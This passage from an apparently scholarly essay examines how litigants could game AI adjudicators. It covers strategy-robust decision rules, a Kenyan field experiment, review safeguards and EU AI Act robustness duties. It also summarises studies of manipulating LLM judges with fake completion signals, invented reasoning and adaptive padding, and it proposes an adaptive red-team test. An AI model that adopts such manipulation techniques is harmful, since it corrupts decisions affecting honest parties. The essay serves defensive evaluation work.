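The objections that courts should treat like cases alike and that people need to predict how courts will rule therefore apply to randomly assigned judges as well as random verdicts. The objection that chance is not a reason seems to apply only to random verdicts. A judge chosen by lot can still explain the decision, and the loser can challenge the explanation on appeal, but a coin toss provides no reasoning to challenge. Samaha doubts that this difference is decisive, because juries give no reasons either, and a judge who admits that the arguments are tied may show the parties more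 respect than one who invents a reason. He still tentatively accepts the ban on random verdicts, because careless judges might toss coins to clear their dockets and the public would lose confidence in the courts.

His defense of coin tosses covers cases in which the judge has made a proper effort and still can't tell who should win. The threshold lottery is much harder to defend. The operator would grant some claims it believes are invalid and refuse others it believes are valid, to influence what other people file. Someone who lost with a valid claim could fairly object that the court had refused it to discourage another person from filing an invalid one.

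Drawing a model from a pool is closer to drawing a judge. Every model responds to the evidence, so a contractor with conclusive proof should win whichever model is drawn. The draw affects the result only when the models disagree. But Samaha's reasons for assigning human judges by lot apply only partly to software. He argues that a lottery fairly shares out the best judges, who are scarce, but an operator can run its best model on every case. He also argues that a lottery respects the mix of judges that the political process has appointed, but no political process appoints a pool of models. His third reason, that random assignment creates a natural experiment, does apply to software. An operator could compare how its models treat similar cases and notice if one had started to favor a particular kind of filing.

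The effect of luck is also easier to see when software decides. A party who loses before one model can run the same file on the other four, whereas someone who draws a harsh human judge can never know how the others would have ruled. If three of the other models would have granted the claim, the party will want to know why a loss that depended on the draw should stand.

The operator could avoid that complaint by letting all five models vote, but voting helps a party that has tested its drafts. With the same five models and ten drafts as in the table, the party would have an 83% chance of finding a draft that wins a majority, compared with a 62% chance of winning before one model drawn at random.

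## Building and testing a system against parties who adapt

An operator that can't depend on secrecy or chance can look for a rule that still works after parties adapt to it. Hardt and colleagues call a learning method "strategy-robust" if it nearly always finds a rule whose accuracy, after parties respond, is close to the best possible. Such a method needs past cases with known answers and an estimate of the effort or expense each change would require of a party. When that estimate takes some simple forms, a computer can find such a rule quickly, but Hardt and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast method works for every form.

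### Raising the bar

The document-counting example shows how a strategy-robust rule can hurt honest people. Valid claims have at least five genuine documents, and parties can profitably add up to three fakes. A published bar of eight documents led to correct decisions on all 1,000 claims, but only because every deserving claimant with five, six or seven genuine documents added enough fakes to reach eight.

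Now suppose that a quarter of those claimants add no fake documents, because they are honest or don't know that others add them. Every undeserving party that would profit from adding fakes still adds them. Suppose also that 75 claims have three genuine documents and 75 have two.

| Documents required | Errors on past files | Valid claims refused in use | Invalid claims granted in use | Total errors in use |
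|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 6 | 200 | 50 | 175 | 225 |
| 7 | 380 | 95 | 100 | 195 |
| 8 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The bar of eight makes the fewest errors in use but the most on past files, where it is only 60% accurate. An operator who compared the bars on past files would choose the bar of five, which makes the most errors in use. But the 100 people who wrongly lose under the bar of eight all have valid claims and submitted honest files. If more than 62.5% of deserving claimants refused to pad, the bar of five would make fewer errors than the bar of eight, and an operator can't learn from past files how many would refuse.

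Making documents harder to fake avoids this problem. If each fake cost as much as winning is worth, nobody would gain by adding one, and a threshold of five would decide every claim correctly without burdening anyone.

### Giving less weight to what is easy to change

Most systems consider several features at once, so the operator can also change how much each one counts. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much weight to give a score that people can inflate. They write the score as

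x = η + mβγ,

where η is the score a person would have with no reason to inflate it, γ is the person's skill at gaming, m is how easy the score is to change, and β is the weight the decision-maker gives it. The decision-maker wants to match η, but a higher weight leads to more gaming.

In their numerical example, η and γ are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and m is also 1. With the best choice of constant, the average squared error is

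(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The error has two terms. The first comes from giving real differences too little weight, and the second comes from rewarding gaming. The best weight is 1 on data from before anyone had a reason to game, but once people respond, that weight gives an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the score. Repeated retraining settles at a weight of about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight once people respond is about 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

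Cutting the weight slightly below 0.68 helps because it noticeably reduces gaming while hardly worsening the fit to the current data. In this example, most of the gain comes from retraining and only a little from the further cut. Frankel and Kartik show that the further cut can matter much more when the people best at gaming tend to have low η.

After cutting the score's weight to 0.59, the operator has to keep it there. People game the score less at that weight, so it looks more reliable in the new data, which suggest a weight of 0.74. A system that retrained automatically each month would raise the weight and bring the gaming back.

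The error in this model comes from differences in how well parties can game the score. If every party inflated its score by the same amount, the operator could subtract that amount. A free drafting tool that brought every filing up to the same standard might make decisions more accurate, even if it gave no party an advantage.

An operator could have another model restate both sides' filings in the same plain style before an LLM adjudicator processes them. This should reduce the effect of tone and layout, and an LLM has no separate weight for polish that the operator could reduce instead. But the restatement might omit an important detail, and parties could start writing for the model that produces it.

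### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested a strategy-robust rule on people who could earn money by gaming it. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and gave them an app that recorded their phone use. Digital lenders in Kenya use similar data to decide who gets a loan. The researchers cite a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

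The experiment had four parts:

1. In some weeks, the app recorded people's normal behavior without rewarding any change. The researchers used this data to predict traits such as income and intelligence.
2. In other weeks, the app paid people to change one randomly chosen behavior. For example, it offered 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each behavior.
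3. The researchers made two kinds of rule for predicting each trait. The standard rule was the one that best fitted normal behavior, and the robust rule allowed for the changes people would make in response.
4. The app then offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people whose phone use made them look like, say, high earners. Some saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much each change would earn.

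The standard rule for income rewarded outgoing calls and incoming texts and penalized outgoing texts. But texts were easy to change. The number of texts people sent responded to payment 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours did. The robust rule kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, cut the penalty for outgoing texts by about three-quarters, and ignored incoming texts except in the evening.

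The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid with perfect knowledge of their traits, across all the traits tested.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behavior, no reward | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The standard rule did slightly better on normal behavior, so a comparison on historical data would have favored it. Once people saw the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a statistically significant difference. Disclosing the standard rule raised error by 23%, while switching to the robust rule and disclosing it at the same time limited the increase to 9.3%.

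When the formula was hidden, people guessed badly at what it rewarded. About 61% of the estimated changes in behavior went against what the rule rewarded, whereas 75% went in the rewarded direction when the formula was shown. Secrecy therefore worked in the short run, but each offer lasted less than a week, so people had little time to probe the formula.

Even the disclosed rules had to be very simple. The app rounded the weights because focus groups had trouble with decimals (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix), and no rule used more than three behaviors. An operator couldn't disclose how an LLM decides in this way, because its decisions don't depend on just three numbers.

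The rules were also poor predictors to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage under disclosure was not statistically significant. Making more calls does not make anyone richer, so the experiment leaves out adaptation that actually strengthens a litigant's case. It is good evidence that anticipating gaming can help, but it gives little indication of how much it would help a court.

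Simpler remedies were less reliable in simulations. Leaving out every behavior that was easy to change discarded useful information. Retraining performed almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. When predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than leaving the rule unchanged.

An operator may not need an expensive experiment to estimate what people can change. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payment. Their predictions correlated only loosely (0.30) with the measured difficulty of changing each behavior, yet rules based on them did much better in simulation for one of two traits and about the same for the other. Experienced lawyers could make similar guesses about which parts of a filing are easiest to manipulate.

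### Safeguards in adjudication

When a system can't rely on a feature that is hard to change, the best substitute is evidence that somebody else can confirm. A party can't easily fake a bank's record of a payment or an email that the opponent also has, because another copy exists. An operator could instruct its system to accept a disputed fact only with such evidence. But a contractor who agreed extra work by telephone would then lose a valid claim, much like the honest claimants who fall short of the bar of eight. Checking that a record is genuine also can't show whether a party shaped it from the start, as some injured people may have done by describing their pain to doctors with Colossus in mind.

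An opponent can fill some of the gaps in a party's account, because the opponent often knows what happened. If a contractor quotes one email from a long exchange, the owner can produce the rest. But if the contractor gains an advantage from the order of its paragraphs, the owner can't answer that without knowing that the order matters. The right to reply also does little good if the other party doesn't use it. One-sided arguments easily sway many LLMs, so undefended claims need extra care. A separate model could argue the absent party's case, though it can't supply facts that only that party knows.

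Standard forms limit what a party can vary. If both sides enter dates, amounts and document numbers in the same fields, tone and layout have much less influence. But forms don't stop parties from entering false answers, and they may have no place for an unusual claim. Forms also make the system easier to copy, because they reduce a filing to a short list of features. Colombia's poverty questionnaire was a standard form, and officials who knew its formula changed the answers on a large scale.

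Human review can catch mistakes obvious to anyone who knows the trade, such as an award for work that the contract plainly excluded. A party would also have to find wording that works on both the model and the reviewer. But reviewers must do more than check the draft, because a draft based on a misleading filing may give clear, sensible reasons for the wrong result and omit the document that would have exposed the problem.

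Suppose gaming leads to 100 wrong drafts, and a reviewer who studied every file would correct 70 of them. If the reviewer studies only 30% of the files and signs the other drafts unchanged, the review corrects about 21, although the safeguard would look the same on paper.

An operator can use practice cases with known answers to measure how far reviewers defer to drafts. Some reviewers decide the cases without a draft, and others first receive a draft that reaches the wrong result. If the first group gets 85% right and the second 50%, the wrong drafts reduced accuracy by 35 percentage points. Asking reviewers to record a provisional decision before opening the draft might reduce this effect, but it would use up much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

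An appeal relies on the losing party, who has the most reason to look for errors, to find them. It works best when the written reasons contain a visible mistake, such as a misread clause. A party that lost because the opponent had tested a hundred drafts may see nothing to appeal. If an appeal costs $5,000 and has a 50% chance of success, it makes financial sense only when more than $10,000 is at stake, so most errors in small claims would stand. Courts can usually set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, which do not normally include factual errors. If another copy of the same model hears the appeal, it could repeat the original error.

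### An adaptive test

Whether these safeguards work together is something an operator can test. In an adaptive test, people or programs try to win undeserved decisions from the system before anyone measures its accuracy. A thorough one would go as follows:

1. The operator freezes the system, including the model, its instructions, its search tools and the procedure for human review.
2. Experts study the full facts of each dispute and rate the merits. They don't know how the system or any judge decided it, and they finish before the advocates start.
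3. Lawyers who know nothing about the system write ordinary filings for both sides. The organizers measure the system's accuracy on these.
4. New advocates receive the access and budgets that real litigants would have. Some get $500 and a public chatbot, like a subcontractor with one dispute. Others get $50,000, a simulator and thousands of past decisions, like an insurer.
5. The organizers pay advocates for winning, with the largest bonuses for winning weak cases. Advocates for the deserving side also prepare, and each side can reply to the other.
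6. The organizers measure accuracy again on the adapted filings, counting wrongly granted and wrongly refused claims separately.
7. Human judges decide disputes of the same kind before and after equally well-funded advocates have studied them.
8. The organizers repeat the test with new disputes whenever the operator changes the system.

The bonuses are necessary because advocates who were paid the same amount for every win would concentrate on close cases, where effort most often changes the outcome. The organizers want to know whether anyone can win a case that should be hopeless.

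The hardest part of testing is establishing who should win. Experts often disagree, and if the organizers keep only the disputes on which experts agree, they will have clear cases that may be harder to game. They could report the close cases separately and use them to measure how often preparation changes the outcome, rather than how accurate the system is. They could also invent disputes, deciding what happened and then writing the documents. The facts would be certain, but invented documents might lack the gaps and contradictions of real ones.

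Comparing the AI with human judges requires many disputes. Suppose that as parties adapt, the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 81% and the judges' from 85% to 80%. If the AI and the judges each decided 400 different disputes, the margin of error on the one-point difference would be about 5.5 points either way, too large to tell which was more accurate. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 12,000 disputes each. Having both decide the same disputes would help, but a test of practical size can reliably detect only large differences. That may be enough, because an operator mainly needs to know whether parties can erase a lead of 5 or 10 points.

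### How much a change of instructions can matter

The test has to cover the whole system because changing only the instructions can greatly affect how easy a model is to manipulate. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RobustJudge, a program that tests 15 kinds of manipulation and 8 defenses on LLMs that grade other systems' answers. In one set of tests, a model compared a good translation with a flawed one that contained text meant to influence the model. The table shows how often one small model, Mistral-7B, failed to choose the good translation under four sets of instructions.

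| Instructions | False sign that the task was finished | Invented reasoning | Several techniques combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 37.5% | 40.8% | 42.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 96.3% | 1.7% | 87.1% |
| Google Vertex | 49.2% | 33.3% | 50.4% |
| Optimized by the researchers | 14.2% | 0% | 38.3% |

Replacing Mistral-7B's Vanilla instructions with Arena-Hard lowered its failure rate against invented reasoning from 40.8% to 1.7%, but raised its failure rate against a false sign that the task was finished from 37.5% to 96.3%. An operator that tested only invented reasoning would have chosen the Arena-Hard instructions and missed the increase in the other failure rate.

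The researchers created the optimized instructions by changing Arena-Hard's one part at a time, tuning them on a different model, OpenChat-3.5, with one kind of manipulation and one pair of languages. The new instructions helped Mistral-7B considerably, but OpenChat-3.5's own average failure rate was about 6% with them, compared with 2% with the original Arena-Hard instructions. Instructions that protect one model may therefore weaken another, so an operator should repeat the test even when only the model changes.

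A newer model isn't necessarily safer either. In a broader comparison, manipulation raised GPT-5's scores more often than the older GPT-4o's, and by more on average. Both have since been superseded, and the small models in the table are even older, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

Defenses can also harm honest users. In one set of translation tests, manipulation succeeded about 60% of the time with no defense. Breaking the text into unusual fragments before grading cut the success rate to 17%, but the grader kept only about 30% of its normal performance on unmanipulated answers. Adding markers or warnings to the instructions preserved over 90% of normal performance but gave almost no protection. An operator that measured only resistance to manipulation would pick the defense that did the most damage to ordinary cases.

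Li and colleagues also tested a commercial grading service run by Alibaba. Standard manipulations hardly changed its scores for a flawed answer. When the researchers adjusted their text in response to the scores and added irrelevant padding, the flawed answer sometimes received about 8 out of 10. This was a single example, and the scores rose and fell unpredictably, but it shows how a system can withstand a fixed list of attacks and still fail against someone who adapts.

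None of these tasks involved legal disputes, and the researchers did not test attackers who knew which defenses were in place. Litigants might know the defenses, especially if the operator publishes them. An adaptive test should therefore describe the defenses to some of the advocates.

### What happens after the test

An adaptive test may last only a few weeks, while litigants have years to adapt. Advocates in a test receive disputes that have already happened, so they can't rewrite contracts, change what doctors record or settle the cases they expect to lose. A short test also leaves no time for tactics to spread as they have in practice. Prosecutors spread the habit of recording drug amounts at a threshold partly by moving to new offices, and a business grew up around demand letters for Colossus.

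Failing to find a weakness is also limited evidence that none exists. If 30 advocates search independently and all fail, the success rate among similar advocates could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 1,000 litigants, that could mean 100 successes, and even one might let many others exploit the weakness if that person sold them the method.

The test can also overstate the danger. Large bonuses may attract more skilled and determined advocates than most small disputes would, and real litigants might avoid tactics that could damage their reputation. Accuracy in real cases could therefore be higher or lower than the accuracy measured at the end of the test, so the operator would still need to audit new cases for several years.

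### The European Union's robustness duty

The European Union's AI Act will require some testing of this kind, though it doesn't mention adaptive tests. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that help judicial authorities interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems used in alternative dispute resolution. *Article 15*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. An AI judge whose accuracy fell from 90% to 73% as litigants adapted would have trouble meeting that standard.

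Another paragraph on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit their vulnerabilities. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. This seems to cover a hidden command. It is less clear whether it covers a tuned brief, because a litigant is authorized to file one and every sentence in it may be true.

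*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which often concerns shifts in the data a system receives. Strategic adaptation has elements of both, since litigants shift the data deliberately but may not be attacking the system. The Act's general duty to perform consistently could therefore apply to briefs tuned to the system, even if the Act's paragraph on third parties does not.

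These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties for the category that includes judicial systems start on December 2, 2027.

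The Act also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy and robustness. If those benchmarks use a fixed set of files, developers could tune their systems to pass them, and the scores would have the same limits as a historical comparison.
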